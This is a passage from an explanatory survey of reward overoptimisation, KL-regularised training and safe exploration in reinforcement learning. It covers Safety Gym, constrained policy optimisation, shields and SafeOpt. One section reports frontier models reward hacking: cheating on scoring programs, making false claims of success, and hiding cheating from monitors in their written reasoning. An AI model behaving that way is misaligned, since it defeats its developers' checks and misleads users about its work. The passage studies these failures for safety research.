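A developer can lower the reward where it is unreliable instead of constraining the policy. One way is to train several reward models and use the lowest score, as offline agents do with value networks. If three reward models score an ordinary answer at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an odd one at 0.5, 3 and 5, the odd answer has the higher average but the ordinary one has the higher minimum. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic adjustments reduced overoptimisation. They also cite a proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds, if the data cover the right answers. But using the minimum helps only if the reward models disagree. If people always preferred the longer answer, every model will have learned to reward length.

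Fresh labels can correct a shared error like this one. The developers train for a while, collect human choices between the new answers, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Splitting the training into k rounds then raises the final gold score by

β · d · log k

With the constants in the table, four rounds would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 4.3. This increase is calculated rather than measured, and the researchers expected the calculation to fail for a large number of very short rounds. Additional rounds also would not correct errors that people make every time they are asked.

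The formula of Aouad and colleagues does not conflict with this, because it assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, without knowledge of the rewards. Fresh labels, by contrast, can be collected on the kinds of outputs that the policy is learning to produce under the current reward model, where that model's errors do the most harm.

To get these labels, the policy has to produce answers unlike those already labelled. If the developers sample unusual answers because they expect to learn from the labels, they are exploring. This does little harm when the answers are text that only a paid labeller reads. It is more dangerous when the policy can send emails or change files, because its actions may take effect before anyone labels them.

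### Low error, high regret

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from training, but a good result does not guarantee a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) summarises a proof of this by six researchers, who call the problem "error-regret mismatch". It occurs when a reward model has a low average error on its data, but the policy that maximises it has high regret, meaning it earns far less true reward than the best policy.

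Suppose a language model should never help people build a bomb, and the reward model has learned to favour refusals. Harmful answers can come in countless styles, for example with every space replaced by a cat emoji. If one style makes up a millionth of the data and the reward model overrates answers in that style by 100 points, its average error rises by only 0.0001 points. But a policy that searches for the highest score will use that style every time.

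The researchers call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below a chosen level leads to a policy with acceptably low regret. They proved that any distribution covering all states and actions is safe if the permitted error is small enough. But the permitted error depends on how often the rarest case appears in the data, so in a realistic problem it may be too small to reach. For any fixed level of error, many distributions are unsafe. If there are enough non-overlapping ways to behave badly, every distribution is unsafe, because none can cover them all well.

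A KL penalty does not remove the problem. The researchers proved that data drawn from the reference policy are unsafe if, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that this policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. If the reference policy gives a bad answer with a probability of one in a million and the reward model overrates it by 20β, the formula for the best policy multiplies the answer's weight by e²⁰, about 485 million. The trained policy then gives that answer 99.8% of the time. Only about two comparisons in a million would have included it, so the check on held-out data would probably have missed it. A hard limit of 5 nats on the KL divergence would be better, but the policy could still give the bad answer 41% of the time.

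This worst-case result shows that a disastrous reward model can pass the check, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Lukas notes that deep learning often does much better than its worst case. Jin and colleagues' guarantee for pessimistic agents places weaker requirements on the data, but it relies on a dependable measure of uncertainty, which large networks still lack.

### Imitating a trusted person

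The proof about KL penalties concerns mistakes in the reward, while Cohen and colleagues look at the reference policy. A KL penalty or limit keeps the agent close to a language model that predicts what people would write, but that model may allow things that people would never do.

Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but an imitator trained on too little data to rule this out assigns a 1% probability to pressing it. Training reduces the KL divergence of the person from the imitator, which is only 0.01 nats here. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

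Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap is widest in unfamiliar situations. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of code needed to write it, and the worse its predictions are, the more weight it loses.

For every hypothesis about the person, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, such as a first email to the White House, and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so if the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write, its weight stays at about a millionth of the first one's. An agent that starts maximising reward when the event happens therefore uses at most 20 bits (14 nats) of divergence in total, however long it goes on acting.

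More training data helps very little. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event that still hasn't happened takes more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The agent in this argument is exploiting a flawed reward rather than exploring, and it does so where the imitator is least able to rule anything out.

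The researchers also tested whether a real language model could be redirected with this little KL divergence. They used Mixtral, an open model, to play a student in a conversation, and trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent's reward was a separate network's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral also served as the reference policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

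With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the network gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Silence increased the total reward because silent exchanges are short, so more of them fit into a conversation. If a friendly exchange took 32 tokens and scored 0.9, eight would fit, for a total of 7.2, while 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens would total 16. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence and continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared the trained teachers with the original, it preferred the original in 85% of pairs at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

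A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to let the agent always do something that Mixtral would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. Silences made up at least as large a share of longer conversations, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per token. They therefore advise developers to watch total divergence rather than divergence per token.

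The experiment supports only part of the argument. Under the theorem, reward-maximising plans should be simple to describe, but silence is simple for other reasons, and Mixtral only roughly resembles an ideal Bayesian imitator. The experiment does show that an agent can steer a predictor of human behaviour towards simple actions that people would not take, even under a fairly tight limit.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

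Cohen and colleagues describe an ordinary KL limit as the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". Their alternative, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", uses a pessimistic imitator. It keeps all the hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
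| A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 5% | 11.7% | 5% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3.3% | 0% |

An agent anchored to the average could choose C with certainty at a KL divergence of log 30, or 3.4 nats. An agent anchored to the pessimistic imitator can never choose C, because two plausible hypotheses assign zero probability to the person choosing it. The last column adds up to 85% because the imitator asks a person for help in the other 15% of cases.

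If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator then also limits its KL divergence from the person, which an ordinary imitator does not guarantee.

Nobody has tested the idea on a language model, because tracking every plausible hypothesis takes too much computation. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how much an agent can outperform people. The guarantee rules out only actions the trusted person would not take, so it does not protect against a harmful action that this person might well try.

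### How often current models exploit their rewards

Flawed rewards still affect language models in everyday use. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to favour answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in training samples that did not use the personality, and OpenAI believes that reusing the model's answers as training examples reinforced it. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and showed the same habit.

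Much recent training replaces the learned reward with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, a 2026 paper, notes that the KL-regularised objective is the same in both cases and only the source of the reward differs. Mentioning a goblin won't help an answer pass an automatic check, but an agent may find a way to pass it without doing the work.

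*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, where o3 could read the whole scoring program, it cheated in about 30% of runs, including every run of one task.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried several instructions on one task, with 20 runs each. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with no extra instruction, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer would have intended. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

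Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no representation of a race's purpose, o3 had some representation of what its users wanted. After one case of cheating, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Dragan had described this possibility in 2024, when she said she no longer worried that models would fail to learn what people want, but that training would optimise something else. This is still misdirected exploitation, because the error is in the values that training has attached to actions, and those values can be wrong even when the agent can describe people's wishes correctly.

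Newer models still do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects results from several groups. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on a coding benchmark came from looking up a known solution. Such tests can overstate how often this happens in ordinary work. The research group Transluce found flagrant or highly consequential misbehaviour, such as false claims of success, in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined.

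It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated less than all its predecessors on coding problems with no honest solution. It still cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20% when told not to. That instruction seems to have worked better than the ones METR gave o3, though the tests differed.

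Most of the sources that Rogero reviews agree that making tests harder to fool reduces cheating. This addresses the flawed reward itself, but someone has to find the flaw first. Often the agent finds it by trying many approaches in training until one scores well for the wrong reason. METR therefore suggests using a monitor to detect cheating and then fixing the scoring program, without punishing the agent. Punishment makes the monitor part of the reward, so the agent may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Rogero cites evidence that models trained with such punishment can keep cheating without revealing it in their written reasoning.

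Anthropic has also tried "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so it is less likely to learn to disregard people's wishes in general. This limits the side effects of cheating but does not repair the reward. Rogero notes that researchers have found gaps in the method and don't fully understand why it works. Ordinary training on human feedback removed the side effects from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

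In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues call reward hacking "really hard to get rid of" in very large training runs and expect it to get harder as models improve. They recommend searching the training tasks for flaws, monitoring what agents do in them, and using inoculation prompting for whatever those steps miss. Anthropic likewise said in September 2026 that it was repairing or removing tasks that reward bad behaviour. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from the same month, the company has also paused its riskiest reinforcement learning.

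## Simulated robots trained under a limit on accidents

In the last three sections, the main danger was an agent acting on a wrong model. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for studying harm from exploration. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that simulators would not be realistic enough for many tasks, especially those involving people. They therefore expected more agents to train in the real world, where a failed experiment could injure someone. Accidents in Safety Gym hurt nobody, but researchers can count them to compare methods.

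### Robots, obstacles and costs

Safety Gym has three robots. Point has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards, Car has two wheels that it must coordinate, and Doggo walks on four legs with 12 controls. Each robot can learn to reach a series of goal areas, press a series of highlighted buttons, or push a box to a series of places. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

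In Safety Gym, the robot must avoid danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, the wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step on which it does something unsafe adds 1 to a running total, which is separate from the reward for the task, so grazing a vase counts as much as hitting a gremlin. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever accidents happen, and the next one starts afresh. A method can therefore do well in Safety Gym without being able to avoid traps.

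A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a four-legged "ant" that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The ant incurred massive costs when the penalty was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

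### A price that rises while the robot breaks the limit

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer chooses an acceptable level of cost instead of a penalty. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. Ray and colleagues set d at 25 units per episode.

Lagrangian methods turn this into an ordinary reward problem by putting a price λ on each unit of cost. The agent maximises J_r − λJ_c, and the price changes as training goes on:

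λ ← max { 0, λ + α (J_c − d) }

The learning rate α sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compares this to fining a self-driving car for collisions and raising the fine until the car has few enough collisions.

Suppose α is 0.01, the price starts at 0, and a short cut through a danger zone earns 5 extra points of reward at a cost of 10 units:

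| Update | Measured cost per episode | Change in price | New price | Net value of the short cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0.01 × (65 − 25) = +0.40 | 0.40 | 5 − 4 = +1 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.01 × (45 − 25) = +0.20 | 0.60 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.01 × (20 − 25) = −0.05 | 0.55 | 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 |

The short cut stops being worthwhile only after the second update, and by then the robot has broken the limit in two rounds of training. The penalty weight can also adjust too slowly when the robot learns something new. In one experiment by Achiam and colleagues, the ant roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 rounds. Its accidents then rose sharply before the penalty weight could adjust. Starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept the Point robot within its limit, but could greatly reduce its reward.

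### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training as well as at the end. At each update, CPO works out from scratch how to meet the limit, rather than carrying over a penalty weight from the previous update.

The difficulty is that the agent has data only on its current policy, π_k, and these say little about how a very different policy would behave. CPO therefore considers only policies within a "trust region" around the current one. At each update it solves

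maximise the average of A(s, a)

subject to J_c(π_k) + average of A_c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

The advantage A(s, a) is how much more return an action brings than the current policy's average in that state, and A_c is the same for cost. The first constraint limits the new policy's estimated cost. The second limits the KL divergence, which language-model training also uses, but measures it from the latest policy, so the policy can change a lot over many updates.

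Suppose the current policy has a cost of 40 per episode, the limit is 25, and the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region is 30. CPO then takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost to 30 regardless of reward. The next trust region might include policies with costs as low as 20, and CPO would select the one with the highest reward among those with a cost of 25 or less.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an exact update can exceed the limit:

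J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected later cost in any state. The bound is very loose in practice. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and with ε = 0.1, it allows a discounted cost 140 units above the limit. A robot that incurred a cost of 1 on every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100. Better evidence for CPO came from the 2017 tests, where it held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it.

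### The benchmark reverses the ranking

Ray and colleagues tested CPO against Lagrangian versions of two standard methods, PPO and TRPO, on 18 environments with three training runs each. They scored each method relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores cost:

| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
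| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the excess cost, while CPO still had 59% of it. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any that keeps it, so the Lagrangian methods clearly rank first. But they also lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return. On the Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 5% of PPO's, so the robot stayed safe mainly by not doing the task.

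Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's poor result to errors in its approximations, which they think matter more in these harder environments. They also left out part of the 2017 method, a learned predictor that raised the estimated cost when an unsafe state seemed likely soon. In 2017 that predictor almost cancelled out the approximation errors, although CPO came close to the limit even without it.

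The ranking also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) built a simple world where the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to a point inside a forbidden zone. In one version with a cost limit of 5, TRPO-Lagrangian went straight through the zone and finished with a cost of 9.0, while CPO finished at 4.9. TRPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight started close to zero and rose slowly, which may explain some of the difference.

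### What a limit of 25 allows

Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. If every policy during training had met the limit exactly, each robot would still have accumulated 250,000 units of cost. Doggo trained for ten times as long, so its total would have been 2.5 million.

Early policies also usually exceed the limit. If the cost starts at 65 per episode and falls steadily to the limit of 25 over the first 2,000 episodes, the excess adds another 40,000 units. The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a robot that spends 250 steps in a danger zone every tenth episode and none in the others meets it just as well as one that spends 25 steps there every episode.

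Some of this harm comes from exploration, since the policies include random actions that help the robot discover better ones. But a robot that takes a shortcut through a danger zone because the penalty for accidents is still too low would do so even if it had nothing to learn. This is misdirected exploitation, and a higher starting penalty would have prevented it.

A safe final policy is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the agent did while learning. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. An agent that meets the limit on average throughout training has a cost rate of 25 / 1,000 = 0.025. They acknowledge that averaging over a long run can hide a bad start. For example, 100,000 units of cost in the first million steps is a rate of 0.1, but nine million more steps without any cost would lower it to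 0.01.

Eckel and colleagues instead measured the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the episode, averaged over the worst tenth of training batches. In one version of their environment, an agent called SAC-Lag finished with a cost of 3.3, below the limit of 5, while TRPO-Lagrangian finished at 9.4. But SAC-Lag had behaved worse in the middle third of training, when its worst unsafe stretches covered 63% of an episode, compared with 22% for TRPO-Lagrangian.

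Wachi, Shen and Sui's *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists which methods guarantee safety during training and which guarantee it only once training has converged. It lists neither guarantee for CPO or the two Lagrangian methods in the benchmark. The methods that do guarantee safety during training typically apply a limit at every step instead of to an average over the episode.

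### Zero limits and newer benchmarks

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* against any limit above zero when an accident could be catastrophic. A limit of 25 may be acceptable for wear on a motor, but not for collisions with a person.

Setting the limit to zero causes problems for both kinds of method. Under the Lagrangian update, the penalty weight on accidents can then never fall, because the number of accidents is never below the limit, so an agent that makes occasional mistakes may end up doing almost nothing. CPO can get stuck on a worse policy. Suppose the best route to a goal passes through a room with a vase in it. Before the robot has learned to steer round the vase, the quickest way to reduce accidents is to stop entering the room. CPO therefore trains the robot to avoid the room, and the robot may never learn the better route.

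Wagner and colleagues' method requires each update to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction. If an update could cut the cost by at most 10 units, a setting of 0.7 requires a cut of 7 and leaves some freedom to improve reward. They proved that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version eventually reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. But they assume training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, and say safe exploration is outside their scope.

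They tested the method on Safety-Gymnasium, an expanded 2023 successor to Safety Gym. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) favors another benchmark, Safe-Control-Gym, which includes drones and a cart that must balance a pole. Researchers also still use CPO as a starting point for new methods, such as the one in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

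Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved the simulation onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks. They compared seven safe methods on eight tasks, and none was best on all of them. Learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. They still call a policy safe if its final cost is below 25, although they also report violations during training. Each run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Point and Car took in Safety Gym. A real robot taking ten steps a second would need about a year and a half to match that, so these results mainly apply to policies that finish learning before anyone uses them.

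### Is a limit part of the objective?

Soon after Safety Gym's release, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated what research on safe exploration is about. Hubinger distinguished exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. A robot explores within an episode when it looks round a corner to find its goal, and ordinary training already rewards this if it helps the robot reach the goal. Exploration across episodes includes trying a strange manoeuvre so that later policies can learn from it. This may reduce the robot's reward in the current episode, so designers have to encourage it deliberately.

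Hubinger argued that safe exploration research tries to make exploration across episodes less harmful. On this view, a constraint is mostly another way of stating the objective, because it tells the agent what people want. It concerns safe exploration only to the extent that it also restricts what the agent tries during training. Hubinger rejected the usual description of the field as preventing accidental mistakes. If a mistake means failing at the agent's own goal, avoiding mistakes is part of being capable.

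Shah replied that he had been reporting how machine-learning researchers use the term, not recommending that definition for very advanced systems. He thought the definition made sense for current systems, because the engineer decides what counts as a mistake. For example, an engineer may want to train a self-driving car without any collisions, and can use what engineers already know to guide the training. Shah also asked for a case that would count as improving exploration across episodes but not as preventing accidental mistakes, or the reverse. Hubinger did not offer one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear meaning.

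The Lagrangian method supports Hubinger's point about constraints, since its penalty for violations changes the reward. But a robot with a perfectly chosen limit may still crash many times before it learns to stay within that limit. Shah pointed out that Safety Gym counts violations throughout training, which makes it a test of exploration across episodes even if the limit is part of the objective. He also thought that its methods were meant to improve exploration, not suppress it. For example, a robot that has hit a wall should remember this and not hit it again.

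One of Safety Gym's developers joked that current methods teach a robot not to run into a wall by letting it do so millions of times. The developer expected the boundary between episodes to fade as agents learn continuously, as people do. Hubinger agreed that the two kinds of exploration could merge, but saw a further problem. An agent with a goal of its own will explore to pursue that goal and has no reason to look for evidence that the goal is wrong, and a limit on accidents would not correct this.

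### Blocking accidents and foreseeing them

Ray and colleagues point out that methods like those in their benchmark, which keep no model of the world and no store of past experience, must keep having accidents to learn about them. One alternative is a shield, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks or replaces dangerous ones. A person can do the same job. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to compute shields automatically from a simplified model of the environment and a set of formal rules about what must never happen. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns. In most of the paper's experiments, the shield also improved learning.

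*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to a slippery grid world with lava. Its software builds a model of the grid, calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching lava after each action, and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold of 1% or 0.1%. The lower threshold keeps the robot further from the lava. Suppose each move has a 5% chance of slipping one square towards the lava. A move beside the lava has at least a 5% risk, so both thresholds block it. One row further away, the robot would have to slip twice in succession to touch the lava, a risk of about 0.25%, so only the 0.1% threshold blocks the move.

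These risks can add up because the threshold applies to each action separately. A robot that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% risk, has a 63% chance of at least one accident.

The guardian of Cai and colleagues, described earlier, is also a shield. Besides replacing forbidden actions, it leaves them out of the agent's value estimates, so the agent doesn't expect rewards from actions it can't take. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, an agent trained behind a filter that blocks unsafe actions eventually performs as well as one trained directly under strict safety constraints.

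Like the guardian, every shield requires someone to know beforehand, at least roughly, which actions are dangerous. This is easy in a grid with visible lava, but it may be most of the difficulty in making a robot safe to work among people.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma) requires the engineer to specify only which states count as accidents, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. The agent learns how the world responds to its actions and looks a short way ahead, so it can also avoid states that make an accident inevitable, such as travelling too fast to stop in time. A car moving at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second, takes four seconds to stop. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, it must look 40 steps ahead.

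In the agent's imagined runs, an accident leads to a reward of −C on every step from then on. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large C must be to make every safe action better than every unsafe one:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and H is the most steps that can pass before an unavoidable accident happens. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must be above about 0.11. After an unsafe action, the agent could then earn at most 9.6 before the accident and would lose more than that afterwards. If the accident could take 100 steps, C would have to be above 1.73, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties.

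Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, including the hopper and the half-cheetah, where an accident meant falling over or hitting the robot's head on the ground. Their method earned at least as much reward as four model-free safe methods, with far fewer accidents. The guarantee assumes that the world has no randomness and that the model's range of predictions always includes what really happens. In theory the agent should plan for the worst of those predictions, but this made it too cautious to explore well, and the researchers used the average instead. The agent began training with random actions to collect data for its first model, so it could have accidents before it could foresee any. For this reason, some methods start inside a region already known to be safe.

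## Exploration outward from a known safe region

An agent could avoid accidents while it learns by starting in a region known to be safe and going further only when it has good reason to think it can do so without harm. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) illustrates this with a beginner flying a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it just off the ground, sets it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by switching it off.

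### Keeping a way back

Most theories of exploration assume an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel pointed out that few physical systems are like this, since a crashed helicopter can't take off again. Their method allows a policy only if

probability of getting home after a recall ≥ δ

The recall can come at any time. The designer chooses the safety level δ, and the probability is an average over all the worlds the agent considers possible.

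In one grid world, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. If it moves east, it must return through a square it hasn't seen. One of the five equally likely heights for that square would block its way, so its chance of getting back is 80%. If δ, the required probability of return, is 1, the agent stays where it is. The method's calculation doubles the 20% risk of being stranded to 40%, so the agent moves east only if δ is 0.6 or lower.

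An agent may fail to get home even if every possible world contains a way home, because it may not know which world it is in. Suppose one of two doors leads home and the other leads into a pit, and each door is equally likely to be the safe one. A way home always exists, but the agent will find it only half the time.

The agent also cannot plan with the average of the possible worlds. Suppose its wheels either always grip a certain slope or never do, again with equal chances. In the average world, each attempt to climb the slope has a 50% chance of success, so the agent gets home within ten attempts with a probability of 99.9%, but the true probability is 50% no matter how often it tries.

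Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy has the required chance of return is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it rules out some safe policies.

They tested the method on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with 15,000 steps per run. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its terrain map:

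| Explorer | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No safety condition | 3,214 |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater and learned little more, so moderate caution improved exploration. But the best result came with a setting that allowed the rover up to a 30% chance of being unable to return.

### SafeOpt: from one safe setting to its neighbours

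A rover that can get home may still do damage on the way. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) addresses this kind of harm in a simpler problem. The agent repeatedly chooses a setting, such as the position of electrodes on a patient's spinal cord, and measures how well it works. Every setting it tries must score above a safety threshold h. The paper's method, SafeOpt, starts with at least one setting already known to be safe.

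It estimates the others with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar scores. For each setting x, the model gives an estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near settings the agent has tried. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation gives a lower bound ℓ(x), and adding it gives an upper bound u(x). A new setting x′ joins the safe set if, for some setting x already in it,

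ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two settings and L is a smoothness constant, the most that the score can change per unit of distance.

Suppose a safe setting has a lower bound of 3, L is 1 and the threshold is 1. The score can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, so every setting within a distance of 2 is safe. If the true constant is 2, the score can fall twice as fast:

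| Distance from the safe setting | Lowest possible score if L = 1 | Lowest possible score if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |

Only settings within a distance of 1 are then certain to be safe. SafeOpt would still accept settings at distances between 1 and 2, some of which may score below the threshold.

SafeOpt tries the setting with the most uncertain score among those in the safe set that might be the best or might enlarge the set. A setting might enlarge the set if a score as high as its upper bound would make new settings safe. In the example, an upper bound of 5 means that a good result could extend the safe distance from 2 to 4. SafeOpt therefore uses optimistic estimates to help choose among settings that are safe even under pessimistic estimates.

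Sui and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting close to the best it can safely reach. It may miss a better setting on the far side of an unsafe gap.

Tests of SafeOpt used stored data, including 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries and a collection of film ratings. In the film test, a recommendation was "unsafe" if the user had rated the film below average. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*. An optimistic method with no safety rule reached its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, before making an unsafe one. SafeOpt made unsafe choices very rarely in both tests.

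### SafeMDP: safe, reachable and with a way out

An electrode array can switch directly between any two settings, but a rover has to drive through the places in between. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore combined SafeOpt's rule with a guaranteed way back. Their method, SafeMDP, lets the agent visit a state only if the state passes the safety rule and the agent can both reach it from the current safe set and get back through states that have also passed.

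The SafeMDP experiments used terrain data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. Slopes steeper than 30° could damage the rover, so the limit was set at 25°, which allows a rise of 47 cm between neighbouring squares instead of 58 cm. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement. When the rover didn't have to keep a way back, it obeyed the slope limit but soon reached a place with no safe exit. When it had to keep a way back but had no slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move, because it planned as if it could drive anywhere. A version that didn't look for places likely to enlarge the safe set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

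SafeMDP assumes that the outcome of each move is deterministic and that the agent already knows it. It also requires a list of all the states, which is impractical for a robot with many joints.

### SOOPER: a cautious policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts from a safe policy instead of a list of safe states. Its method, SOOPER, needs a prior policy that keeps accidents within a limit but may earn little reward. This policy can come from a simulator or from stored data. A second policy learns to earn more reward, and the prior policy takes over when the second one might break the limit.

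At each step t, the learning policy proposes an action a in state s. The robot carries it out only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

where d is the limit on total cost per episode. Q is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking this action and then leaving everything to the prior policy. It consists of the cost the model predicts plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way.

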